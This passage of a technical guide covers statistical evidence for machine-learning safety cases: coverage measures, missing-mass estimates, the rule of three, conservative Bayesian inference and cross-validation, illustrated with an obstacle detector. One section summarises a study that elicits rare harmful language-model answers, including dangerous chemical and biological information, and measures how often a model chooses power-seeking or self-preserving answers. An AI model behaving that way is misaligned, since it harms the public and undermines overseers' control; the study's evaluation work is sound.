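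Spheres and kernel densities also need a common scale for different factors, so someone must decide how many metres of visibility count as equal to 10 km/h. Hull coverage needs no common scale, because rescaling an axis changes the volumes of the hull and the ODD in the same proportion. None of the three measures suits categories such as types of road sign, which have no natural order or distances between them.

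### Comparison with a target distribution

The measures so far concern completeness. To check representativeness, developers compare the data with a target distribution, which is their best statement of how often each condition occurs in use. Suppose there are *k* bins, with a target share *p*ᵢ for bin *i*, and the data have *n* inputs, of which *O*ᵢ (a share *q*ᵢ) fall in bin *i*. Three common measures are:

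- chi-squared: χ² = Σ (*O*ᵢ − *np*ᵢ)² / *np*ᵢ
- Cramér's V: V = √(χ² / *n*)
- Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence: KL = Σ *p*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ / *q*ᵢ)

All three are zero when the data match the target exactly. The chi-squared test rejects the data if χ² exceeds a threshold that depends on the number of bins. With four bins and the usual 5% significance level, the threshold is 7.8. Cramér's V and the KL divergence have no built-in threshold, but Stefani and colleagues propose bands for both, from "excellent" (V below 0.10, KL below 0.05) to "fail" (V of at least 0.40, KL of at least 0.50). They present the bands as engineering guidance, not regulatory limits.

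The first three data sets below use the target from the pedestrian example, with shares of 60%, 25%, 10% and 5%. The last uses only two bins, one for overturned lorries and one for everything else.

| Data | χ² | Chi-squared verdict | Cramér's V | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 images: 61%, 25%, 10%, 4% | 2.2 | Accept | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| 1,000,000 images, same shares | 2,167 | Reject | 0.05 | 0.001 |
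| Set B, 1,000 images | 89 | Reject | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| 10,000 images, no overturned lorry | 1.0 | Accept | 0.01 | 0.0004 |

The first two rows show why the chi-squared test rejects almost any large data set. No real data set matches its target perfectly, and if the shares are off by a fixed amount, χ² grows in proportion to *n* while the threshold stays the same. In this example, the test would reject the data from about 3,600 images upwards. Cramér's V removes this effect by dividing χ² by *n*, which is why Stefani and colleagues use it after the chi-squared test rejected even their best-matched parameter.

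On set B, V is just under 0.30, which counts as "moderate", but the KL divergence is a "fail" because of the empty bin. That bin's share *q*ᵢ is zero, which would make the KL divergence infinite, so Stefani and colleagues replace the zero with one in a million. With one in ten thousand, the KL divergence would be 0.28, which is also "moderate". To limit this problem, they require every bin to contain data before they rely on either measure.

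The last row matters most for safety. A condition that makes up 0.01% of the input distribution can be missing altogether, and the data will still score as excellent on both V and KL, because each measure weights a discrepancy by how common the condition is. The chi-squared result is also unreliable here, because the test normally needs an expected count of at least five in each bin, and the expected number of lorries is one.

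### Where the target distribution comes from

The quality of the target limits the quality of the comparison. Stefani and colleagues rank the possible sources for a target in order of preference: data from real operations, representative simulations, an assumption based on physics, and expert knowledge or existing standards. If none is available, they mark the parameter as undefined. Developers should always record the source, because a poor score may be due to a bad target. In the collision-avoidance study, the authors attribute part of the altitude mismatch to the broad bell curve they had assumed.

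Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems*, add published statistics, such as traffic surveys and weather archives, to the possible sources. They also warn against multiplying the frequencies of separate factors. In their example, 40% of driving is urban and 30% is in adverse weather. If the two were independent, 12% of driving would be urban and in adverse weather. The correct figure is 15%, because adverse weather is more common on the example's urban roads than on its highways.

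Their main contribution is a way to carry uncertainty about the target through to the result. The analyst starts with a prior estimate *y* of a condition's share and a strength *m*, which says how many observations that estimate is worth. After *n* field observations, of which *c* show the condition, the updated estimate is

(*my* + *c*) / (*m* + *n*)

The analyst can use ranges for *y* and *m* instead of single values. Suppose experts put the share of driving time spent on wet roads at night between 5% and 20%, and think their judgement should count as between five and 20 observations. If four of 100 randomly sampled moments of driving show a wet road at night, the updated estimate of that share lies between 4.0% and 6.7%. This range reflects only disagreement about the prior. Chance variation in a sample of 100 adds uncertainty, since four cases are compatible with a true share from about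 1% to 10%.

The analyst then compares the test scenarios with every target in the range and reports the smallest and largest distance. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues use two distances. Total variation, ½ Σ |*q*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ|, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of conditions. For set B it is 0.10. The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two. The average is above zero wherever either distribution is, so empty bins need no artificial value. For set B it is 0.02.

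In the paper's numerical example, 1,600 scenarios in 32 categories had a total variation distance of between 0.0011 and 0.0045 from the estimated target. This is very close for a set that deliberately over-represented bad weather, night and heavy traffic, apparently because the scenarios' own counts served as the field observations. The distance doubles each time the strength of the prior doubles, as the formula predicts in that case. The example therefore illustrates the calculation but does not show that the scenarios resemble real driving. The paper lists the dependence between the two distributions as a problem for future work.

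### Missing mass

None of these measures estimates how much of the input distribution consists of things that nobody has yet seen. Statisticians call this the missing mass. If *p*ₛ is the probability of kind *s* in use, then

missing mass = Σ *p*ₛ, over all kinds *s* absent from the sample

The missing mass equals the probability that the next draw will be of a new kind (*Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials*, 2026). Statisticians call one minus the missing mass "sample coverage", which is narrower than sampling coverage as defined here.

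The standard estimate goes back to wartime cryptographic work by I. J. Good and Alan Turing, according to Skorski (2021), in *Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator*. It is the number of kinds seen exactly once, *f*₁, divided by the sample size:

estimated missing mass = *f*₁ / *n*

The method treats each of the *n* images in the sample in turn as if it were the next draw, and checks whether its kind appears among the others. The kind is absent only if it appears once in the full sample. If *f*₁ kinds appear once, then *f*₁/*n* is the share of images that would have been new.

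A kind with probability *p* appears exactly once in *n* independent draws with probability *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹. Summing over all kinds gives the expected value of *f*₁, and dividing by *n* gives the expected value of *f*₁/*n*, which is Σ *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹. Since (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ is the probability that a kind is absent from *n* − 1 draws, this sum is exactly the expected missing mass for a sample of *n* − 1. On average, *f*₁/*n* therefore overestimates the missing mass for the full sample of *n*, but by no more than 1/*n*.

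If 30 kinds of obstacle appear once each among 10,000 images, for example, the estimated chance that the next image shows a new kind is 0.3%, or about one in 333. Developers only need to recognise whether two images show the same kind, whereas bins require a list of kinds in advance.

*STADS* (2018) applies the method to a fuzzer, a program that tests software by running it on huge numbers of generated inputs. A "kind" here is a path through the software's code. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, the fuzzer had found 447 paths exactly once, so the estimated probability that the next input would follow a new path was about 7 in a million. A second estimate, based on the numbers of paths seen once and twice, was that the fuzzer had found only 77.6% of the paths it could reach. Both figures can be right because the undiscovered paths were numerous but very rarely taken, so a developer could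 report either 99.999% or 78% coverage for the same test.

The estimate depends on several assumptions:

- The inputs must be independent draws from the input distribution. Set B is not such a draw. It has no kind with only one image, so the estimate is zero, although the true missing mass is 5%. Video causes a similar error, because every scene appears in many frames and few kinds are seen only once. Counting separate journeys instead of frames reduces the problem.
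- The definition of a kind must suit the purpose. If every image is its own kind, the estimate is 100%. If all road scenes are one kind, it is zero.
- The rare kinds must leave some trace in the sample. *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018) cites a proof that the estimate becomes accurate, relative to the true value, if the probabilities of rare kinds fall off roughly as a power law. It may not do so otherwise. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) adds that no estimator can achieve this for every distribution.

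For example, if the obstacle detector's 10,000 images contain no overturned lorry and at least two examples of every other kind of obstacle, the estimated missing mass is zero, but the true missing mass is 0.01%, the share of overturned lorries. This error is well within the method's limits. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst-case mean squared error between 0.6080/*n* and 0.6179/*n*. For 10,000 images, the typical error is therefore up to about 0.8 percentage points, nearly 80 times the share of overturned lorries.

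Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, extend the idea from kinds with no examples to kinds with fewer than τ examples. Overall accuracy is then a weighted average:

accuracy = (1 − *B*) × accuracy on well-sampled kinds + *B* × accuracy on the rest

where *B*, the blind-spot mass, is the total probability of the poorly sampled kinds. If *B* is 5%, and a model is right 99% of the time on well-sampled kinds and 60% of the time on the rest, its overall accuracy is about 97%. The equation is always true, but the 60% is the figure that developers are least able to measure.

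Pal and colleagues report that about 95% of the probability lay in kinds with fewer than five examples, both for movement data from wearable sensors and for 275 hospital admissions. They had divided the sensor data finely, and smaller experiments confirmed that finer divisions increase the blind-spot mass. They also used each kind's share of the sample as its probability, so kinds with no examples were given zero probability. Their percentages therefore measure how thinly the data were spread over the chosen kinds, but do not estimate the probability of kinds missing from the sample. In one of the sensor data sets, each five-second window overlapped the next by half, so the samples were not independent.

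### Coverage in a learned feature space

For images, people can list factors such as weather and time of day, but not everything that makes one picture differ from another. An alternative is to let a second neural network find the factors. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2023), in *Input Distribution Coverage*, use a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers and then reconstructs the image from them. The numbers act as coordinates in a "latent space". To measure coverage, they:

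1. train the autoencoder on the same data as the model under test;
2. discard test images that look unlike the training data;
3. convert each remaining image into its coordinates, ignoring any coordinate that hardly varies from image to image;
4. divide each coordinate into intervals that are equally probable;
5. count the *t*-way combinations of intervals that the test images contain, and divide by the number that are feasible.

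A combination is infeasible if it lies outside the region that contains a chosen share of the distribution, such as 99.99%. A developer of a critical system would choose a higher share.

The worked example uses small black-and-white pictures of simple shapes. Five of the autoencoder's ten coordinates carried information, and these appeared to correspond to horizontal position, vertical position, size, rotation and shape. Dividing each of the five into four intervals gave 20 single intervals to cover. The filter rejected one of the four test images because it was completely black. The other three covered 11 of the 20 intervals, or 55%. The autoencoder can also run in reverse to generate images, and two images generated for the missing intervals brought coverage to 100%.

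The method stops unrealistic images from inflating the score, but it can miss rare events. If the training data contain no overturned lorries, the autoencoder is unlikely to learn a coordinate for them. A test image of one may differ so much from the training data that the filter discards it, in which case the score is the same whether or not the developers test that case. The score measures coverage of the variation in the training data, so it can reach 100% even if those data are narrow.

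Cody and Freeman also use the labels. They transform the data so that examples of different classes lie further apart, divide each new axis into five bins, and calculate set-difference coverage in this binned space. The axes then reflect differences that matter for the classification, but the results correspond to a model's errors more closely on some data sets than on others.

### Whether people choose the right factors

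Ryan and McDermid, in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, object to relying on factors that people have chosen. A network responds to arrays of numbers, and conditions that are difficult for a person, such as fog, may not be difficult for the network. Their example is street art that an object detector identified as a bus. Test data could fill every cell of an ODD that lists weather, lighting and road type without including any street art. They argue that testing based mainly on such lists leads to false confidence, and that developers should examine the network to find the conditions it can handle. They say they do not know how feasible this is.

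The objection is right about completeness, but the factors that people list are still needed. Weather services record how often it rains, but no comparable records exist for the coordinates of a space learned by an autoencoder. Without frequencies in use, a developer cannot check representativeness or turn test results into an error rate. Drivers and regulators also need limits stated in terms they can observe. A learned space also may not match what the model under test responds to, because an autoencoder of the kind that Dola and colleagues use learns to reconstruct images, not to detect pedestrians.

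The two kinds of measure work better together. Factors chosen by people determine which conditions the developers collect and how much weight each receives. A learned space can then reveal variety within a cell, for example by showing that the images of dry roads by day fall into several clusters. If the detector's errors concentrate in a cluster of painted walls, the developers can add murals to the ODD as a factor, estimate how common they are, and collect more images of them. Dola and colleagues describe a similar division of labour between criteria based on a system's inputs and criteria based on its internal workings, which software testers already regard as complementary. The approach still needs at least a few images of the troublesome condition, because a condition absent from the data cannot form a cluster.

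## Theory: what a passed random test proves about rare failures

Coverage measures need a list of conditions or a definition of distance, and either may leave out the condition that matters. A random test needs neither, but developers must draw the test inputs independently from the input distribution. They can then use the number of failures to bound the model's overall failure rate, including failures from causes nobody has thought of. When failures are rare, however, a useful bound can require an impractical number of tests.

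### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails on a share *p* of its inputs in use. Each randomly drawn test input passes with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* independent tests all pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A perfect score becomes less likely as *p* rises. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which its probability falls to 5%:

1. Set (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.
2. Take logarithms of both sides, which gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.
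3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If *n* random tests all pass, the failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, which statisticians call the rule of three. *Proportional sampling strategy* (Chen, Tse and Yu, 2001) gives the exact upper limit for any confidence level 1 − α as 1 − α^(1/*n*). For 99% confidence, the approximate limit is 4.6/*n*.

The developers of the obstacle detector tested it on 10,000 random images and saw no failures, so their 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000. The true rate is 1 in 10,000, because the detector misses every overturned lorry, so the limit is correct despite this fault. At a million independent images a day, the limit allows up to 300 failures daily. It applies only to the overall rate, so those failures could be spread across harmless situations or all occur in one dangerous one.

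The 95% means that if the true rate were above 3 in 10,000, fewer than 5% of such tests would end in a perfect score. It does not mean that this detector has a 95% probability of being below the limit. That probability would depend on what the developers knew beforehand. The same calculation puts an upper limit on how common any one named kind of absent input can be, but not on the missing mass, which is the combined frequency of all the absent kinds.

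| Failure rate to rule out | Tests without failure, 95% confidence | Tests without failure, 99% confidence | Time for 95% at one image per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 50 minutes |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 8 hours |
| 1 in a million | 3.0 million | 4.6 million | 35 days |
| 1 in a billion | 3.0 billion | 4.6 billion | 95 years |

A model also has to be much better than its target to have a good chance of passing. A detector that fails on 1 in 20,000 images is twice as good as the target of 1 in 10,000, but it has only a 22% chance of a perfect score on 29,956 images. For a 90% chance, its failure rate would have to be about 1 in 284,000.

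The rule also assumes that the tests are independent. Suppose the 10,000 images came from 100 drives, with 100 images each, and that all the images from one drive pass or fail together. The developers would then have only 100 independent tests, and the limit would be 3% instead of 0.03%. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) allows for such clustering by adding a second unknown to the calculation, the probability that the next run fails if the last one did. The rule also assumes that the developers mark every answer correctly. Finally, it assumes that they test one fixed model, so it does not apply directly to results pooled from the different models of a cross-validation.

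### When the test finds failures

If *k* of the *n* tests fail, the upper limit is the value of *p* at which *k* or fewer failures would have a 5% probability:

Σ C(*n*, *i*) *p*ⁱ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summed from *i* = 0 to *k*

Here C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* tests from *n*. The bound is the upper end of the Clopper-Pearson interval, and with no failures it reduces to the formula above.

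| Failures observed | 95% upper limit for 10,000 tests | Tests needed to rule out 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 in 10,000 | 3.0 million |
| 1 | 4.7 in 10,000 | 4.7 million |
| 2 | 6.3 in 10,000 | 6.3 million |
| 5 | 10.5 in 10,000 | 10.5 million |

After one failure in 10,000 tests, the two-sided 95% interval for the failure probability runs from about 0.025 to 5.6 in 10,000, so its upper end is about 220 times its lower end.

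Developers who find a failure will usually fix it, but they cannot then delete it from the count. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that there is no bound on how much less reliable the system could become. Retraining a neural network can change its behaviour on any input, so the developers need to start a new count for the new model, using images that played no part in the repair.

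### Why testing alone cannot show very high reliability

Civil aviation commonly requires fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per flight hour. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that a system failing at this rate would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. They do not think the requirement is excessive, since an aircraft has many critical systems.

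In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) at NASA calculated how long it would take to test such a claim. Their example is a system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years. With ten thousand copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years. If the system processes ten inputs per second, the permitted failure rate per input is 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵.

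One possible way around this is to fix faults as they appear and extrapolate the improvement with a reliability growth model. Butler and Finelli tried this on published data from six programs. In one of them, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.00077 over six recorded fixes. If the trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and the last would take about 340,000 years of testing to find.

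Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so each later fault takes longer to find and fixing it improves reliability less. In their data from a command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, but the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of execution.

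They then consider the best possible result, a test of length *t*₀ with no failures. For an observer with no earlier knowledge of the system, the probability that it survives a further time *t* is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

If *t* equals *t*₀, the probability of surviving the further *t* hours is one half. A thousand hours without failure therefore justify even odds of another thousand, and even odds of a billion hours require a billion hours of failure-free testing. Earlier knowledge can improve the odds, but most of the confidence then has to come from that knowledge. For example, an observer who wants a median time to failure of 10⁶ hours but can test for only 10³ hours must already believe in roughly that median before testing.

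Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly but can process them quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the 10⁻⁹ target requires 1.3 years of testing instead of 1.14 million years. A model that reads occasional medical scans is closer to this case than one that processes a continuous camera feed. However, someone still has to establish the right answer for every test input, and Butler and Finelli note that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it.

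Computers have become much faster since 1993. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that very long simulated tests are now feasible, but argue that other doubts then limit what the tests can show, such as whether the test equipment works properly and marks the answers correctly. They also reject the fixed limits, such as a failure probability of 10⁻⁴, that others had attributed to them. The limit depends on the system and on how much evidence its developers can collect.

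### How many miles a car must drive

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Showing with 95% confidence that self-driving cars have a death rate no higher than this would take 275 million miles of driving without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

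Estimating the rate takes far longer than showing that it is below a given limit. The relative uncertainty in a rate based on *x* events is about 1.96/√*x*, so an estimate accurate to within 20% requires observing (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths. At the human fatality rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

Fleets have since become much larger. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) puts the company's total at 271 million autonomous miles, close to Kalra and Paddock's figure. Their figure holds only if there are no deaths, and one death would raise it to 435 million. It also holds only if all the miles come from one system in one kind of use, but a company changes its software and service area over the years.

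More common events are easier to measure. An independent study covered in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo, over about 50 million autonomous miles, and 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's cars had about 64 crashes, enough to estimate their crash rate to within 25%. A low crash rate does not prove a low death rate, because the rare situations that kill people may differ from those that cause ordinary collisions.

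### Credit for earlier evidence

Kalra and Paddock's calculation ignores everything known about a car except its mileage. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a system-safety mailing list from someone who co-wrote a later reanalysis, objects that nobody would develop a vehicle without taking many precautions first. It argues that the more realistic question is how much the driving adds to the confidence those precautions already justify.

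Bayesian inference answers such questions by combining the test results with a prior distribution, which describes beliefs before the test. Experts can rarely justify a complete prior distribution, and for rare failures its exact shape can determine the answer. Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) requires only a partial belief from them. Of all the prior distributions that fit this belief, it uses the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) sets out an early version.

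Suppose the obstacle detector must fail on no more than 1 in 20,000 images. From simulations and an earlier model, an assessor is 90% confident that it fails on no more than 1 in 100,000. The least favourable prior puts 90% of the probability at exactly 1 in 100,000 and the other 10% just above 1 in 20,000. After *n* tests without failure, the confidence that the detector meets the requirement is at least

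θ(1 − *e*)ⁿ / [θ(1 − *e*)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *r*)ⁿ]

where θ is the initial confidence (0.9), *e* is the rate it refers to (1 in 100,000) and *r* is the required rate (1 in 20,000). For 10,000 images this gives 93%. Reaching 95% would take about 18,700 images, compared with 60,000 under the rule of three.

The saving comes entirely from the prior belief, which is wrong here. The detector fails on 1 in 10,000 images, ten times the rate the assessor believed in and twice the permitted rate, so the passed test has raised confidence in a false claim from 90% to 93%. An assessor who started at 50% would have finished at 60%. Under the formula, passing tests raises the guaranteed confidence only if the prior belief concerns a failure rate lower than the permitted one. If *e* equals *r*, the guaranteed confidence stays at θ however many tests the detector passes.

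*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applies CBI to self-driving cars and argues that it reduces the risk of unintentionally misusing Bayesian methods. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) concedes that CBI does not fully solve the problem of ultra-high reliability, because the earlier evidence would have to support very strong beliefs. CBI is therefore most useful for moderate reliability targets and for making the assessor's assumptions visible.

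### Weighting and simulating rare conditions

In reliability engineering, an operational profile is a list of the conditions in which a system is used, with the share of each. Engineers can use it to test rare conditions heavily and reweight the results afterwards, as with set A in the pedestrian example, or to recalculate the result for another place. The overall failure rate in that example was 2.95%, but it would be 4.9% if wet roads at night made up 10% of driving instead of 5%, with the share of dry roads by day reduced to match.

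The recalculation assumes that the shares are right and that the failure rate within each condition stays the same. Wet roads at night in another country may have different markings, lighting and traffic. Chen and colleagues add that the profile is often unknown for a new product, varies between users and may change over time.

In importance sampling, developers simulate rare conditions more often than they really occur, then weight each result by its real probability divided by its simulated probability. Suppose an overturned lorry appears in one real image in 10,000, but developers put one in every tenth simulated image. A thousand simulated images will contain about 100 lorries, each with a weight of 0.0001/0.1 = 0.001. If the detector misses all 100, the estimated failure rate is 100 × 0.001 / 1,000, or 1 in 10,000, which matches the real frequency of overturned lorries. Ordinary random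 sampling would need about a million images to collect 100 lorries.

To do this, the developers had to know that overturned lorries matter and how common they are. If they got the frequency wrong by a factor of ten, the estimate would be wrong by the same factor. If the simulator never generates a lorry on its side, the estimate leaves out those failures. The simulated images also have to affect the detector in the same way as real ones.

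Subset simulation searches for a rare failure in stages. For a collision-avoidance system, developers might simulate random encounters between two aircraft and keep the 10% in which the aircraft come closest. They then generate variations of these encounters, keep the closest 10%, and repeat. If collisions make up 10% of the encounters at the sixth stage, the estimated probability of a collision is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. With 1,000 simulations per stage, this takes about 6,000 runs, whereas simple random simulation would need about a million to produce one collision on average.

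This works if near misses lead towards collisions. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that software often lacks such continuity, because its failures come from particular combinations of events rather than from too much of some identifiable stress. Distance between aircraft is a natural measure of danger, but if a detector recognises every upright lorry and no overturned one, there is no sequence of near misses to follow.

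### Whether covering every region improves the result

Software testers have long debated whether to divide the inputs into regions and test each one, called partition testing, or to draw all the tests at random. *An Evaluation of Random Testing* (Duran and Ntafos, 1984) reported simulations in which random testing was often more cost-effective. On average, 32 random tests were as likely to find a failure as 25 planned tests, one in each of 25 regions.

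Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, varied the number of regions, the tests per region and the failure rates in Duran and Ntafos's model. Random testing was at least 80% as effective as partition testing in all these variations. The gap widened when they placed the failures mainly in regions that random tests seldom reach. In one such case, partition testing found a failure 71% of the time and random testing 48%. They concluded that partition testing helps only when it puts more tests where failures are likely.

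An example shows both outcomes. Suppose 90% of driving is on dry roads and 10% on wet roads, and developers can run 100 tests. One detector fails only on wet-road images, at a rate of 1 in 20, and another fails only on dry-road images, at a rate of 1 in 180. Both have an overall failure rate of 1 in 200. The table shows the probability of finding at least one failure.

| Allocation of 100 tests | Fault on wet roads | Fault on dry roads |
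|---|---|---|
| Random | 39% | 39% |
| 50 dry, 50 wet | 92% | 24% |
| 90 dry, 10 wet | 40% | 39% |

Equal coverage more than doubles the chance of finding the wet-road fault because it runs 50 wet-road tests instead of an expected ten. It reduces the chance of finding the dry-road fault because it runs 40 fewer tests on dry roads. In *Analyzing partition testing strategies*, Weyuker and Jeng (1991) analysed such trade-offs mathematically and showed that partition testing is never worse than random testing if all regions are the same size and receive the same number of tests.

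Chen and colleagues extended the guarantee to regions of different sizes, provided that each region gets tests in proportion to its size. They also proved that no other allocation is safe for every program. The guaranteed gain may be tiny, as in the last row of the table. They cite an experiment on programs with deliberately inserted errors, in which dividing the inputs into equal regions with one test each improved fault detection by about 7.5% on average.

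Later work was more favourable to partition testing. Gutjahr (1999) showed that treating failure rates as known, as earlier comparisons had done, systematically favours random testing. *A Statistical Assessment of Some Software Testing Strategies* (1998) also found that some earlier conclusions against partition testing were incorrect. These results concern the chance of finding a fault, but a safety case also depends on what developers can claim when they find none.

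If every test passes, and the developers know nothing about where failures lie, the 95% limit on the overall failure rate is approximately

3 × the largest value of (share of region in use / number of tests in region)

With 90 dry and 10 wet tests, the limit on the overall failure rate is 3 × 0.9/90, or 3%, the same as for 100 random tests. With 50 of each, it is 3 × 0.9/50, or 5.4%. No allocation can bring it below 3/*n*, so covering every region does not improve the overall limit, and covering them equally makes it worse. Equal coverage does improve the limit for wet roads alone, from about 26% after ten tests without failure to about 6% after fifty.

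Making a separate claim about each region requires many tests. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 for each of the road-sign classifier's 16,856 combinations would take 2,995 images per combination, or about 50 million in total. Testing each region only once shows little. Hamlet and Taylor calculate that one successful test in each of 100 regions gives high confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 25.

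Coverage is much more valuable when a region consists almost entirely of failures. If the developers list "overturned vehicle" as a condition, one suitable image will expose the detector's fault, whereas random testing would need 29,956 images for a 95% chance of including one. Hamlet and Taylor agree, despite their paper's title, and describe partition testing as the only way to address catastrophic failures that may be too infrequent to appear before use. A complete test set can therefore be the best way to find a suspected rare failure without being evidence that there are no unsuspected ones.

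### Extrapolating from small risks to large ones

The rule of three uses only whether each test passed. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to learn more from passed tests by measuring how close each came to failing. A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same query can produce mostly safe answers and an occasional harmful one. The paper calls the share of harmful answers the query's elicitation probability. A query with a probability of 1 in 10,000 will almost certainly pass a single test, but it is riskier than one with a probability of 1 in a billion.

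Their method forecasts the highest elicitation probability among a much larger number of queries:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability *p* of each test query, either by sampling many answers or by calculating the probability of a particular harmful answer from the model's outputs.
2. Convert each *p* into a score, −ln(−ln *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of the share of queries above it.
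4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in use.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. It implies that −ln *p* for the riskiest query shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 1 in a million, and the riskiest in 1,000 has 1 in 10,000. Then −ln *p* has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by a third twice more, the probability is about 1 in 460 for the riskiest query in 10,000 and 1 in 60 for the riskiest in 100,000.

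Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but some misses were so large that the average error was a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was off by a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

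They also forecast how often queries would exceed a chosen risk level when no query in the test had done so. These forecasts were typically off by a factor of six or seven, compared with a factor of thousands for the simpler method. In another experiment, they gave a model 100,000 different sets of background instructions and measured how often it chose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. Their forecasts of how many sets would lead to such choices were typically off by a factor of about 11.

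The forecasts are best estimates with no margin of error, but a safety case needs an upper limit. They depend on ten data points, so another random set of queries could give a noticeably different line. Jones and colleagues checked them only up to about 1,000 times the size of the test, although a widely used model may receive billions of queries. They also drew the test queries and the later queries from the same distribution, and acknowledge that real users may change their behaviour or adapt their attacks.

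The method also assumes that the riskiest test queries are a guide to even riskier ones that the test missed. For the obstacle detector, developers could try something similar with the confidence score that many detectors give each object. They might use low scores for half-hidden lorries to forecast occasional misses in heavier traffic, but they could not forecast the failure on overturned lorries this way if it has a separate cause and upright lorries all score high. Jones and colleagues suggest continuing the measurements after release, when developers can update the forecast with real queries and check whether the line still fits.

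## Theory: what cross-validation folds can show

The limits from random testing apply to one fixed model tested on images it was not trained on. Developers with little data may be unable to set aside enough images for testing, so they may offer cross-validation results as evidence instead.

### The argument for folds as coverage evidence

Suppose the developers of an obstacle detector have 2,000 images, of which 40 show rain at night. If they set aside a random fifth for testing, the test set will contain about eight of those 40. Eight images without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 31% in those conditions. Five-fold cross-validation tests all 40, each with a model that did not train on it, and each model trains on about 32 of them. If the 40 results could be treated as one test, no failures would lower the limit to 7%.

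Developers can also use folds to hold each operating condition out of training in turn. A single test set might hold back one site to measure how a model performs there without training images from it. With one fold per site, developers repeat this for every site, so the result does not depend on which one they happened to hold back.

Comparing the folds shows where performance is uneven. *A Large Open Multi-Energy Corpus of Soil Compaction Tests, with Machine-Learning Baselines* (2026) describes a soil-density model tested by leaving out each of 162 groups of measurements in turn. The error was 0.066 tonnes per cubic metre for the median group and 0.268 for the worst. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, construct a similar example with brain recordings from 30 people, in which the model's accuracy averages 71% but ranges from 50% to 95% between people.

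These are advantages over a small test set. Their value in a safety case depends on which conditions the folds contain and how far results for the fold models apply to the released model.

### A table of folds and conditions

A table of folds against conditions makes gaps easier to find. In this invented example, the 2,000 images come from four sites, and each fold holds out one site. Each cell gives the number of errors and the number of images tested.

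| Site held out | Day, dry | Night, dry | Day, rain | Night, rain | Snow | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour | 4 / 300 | 3 / 100 | 2 / 80 | none | none | 1.9% |
| City | 3 / 300 | 2 / 120 | 2 / 60 | none | none | 1.5% |
| Motorway | 5 / 350 | 4 / 150 | 1 / 40 | 12 / 40 | none | 3.8% |
| Village | 3 / 300 | 6 / 60 | 4 / 100 | none | none | 2.8% |
| All sites | 1.2% | 3.5% | 3.2% | 30% | – | 2.6% |

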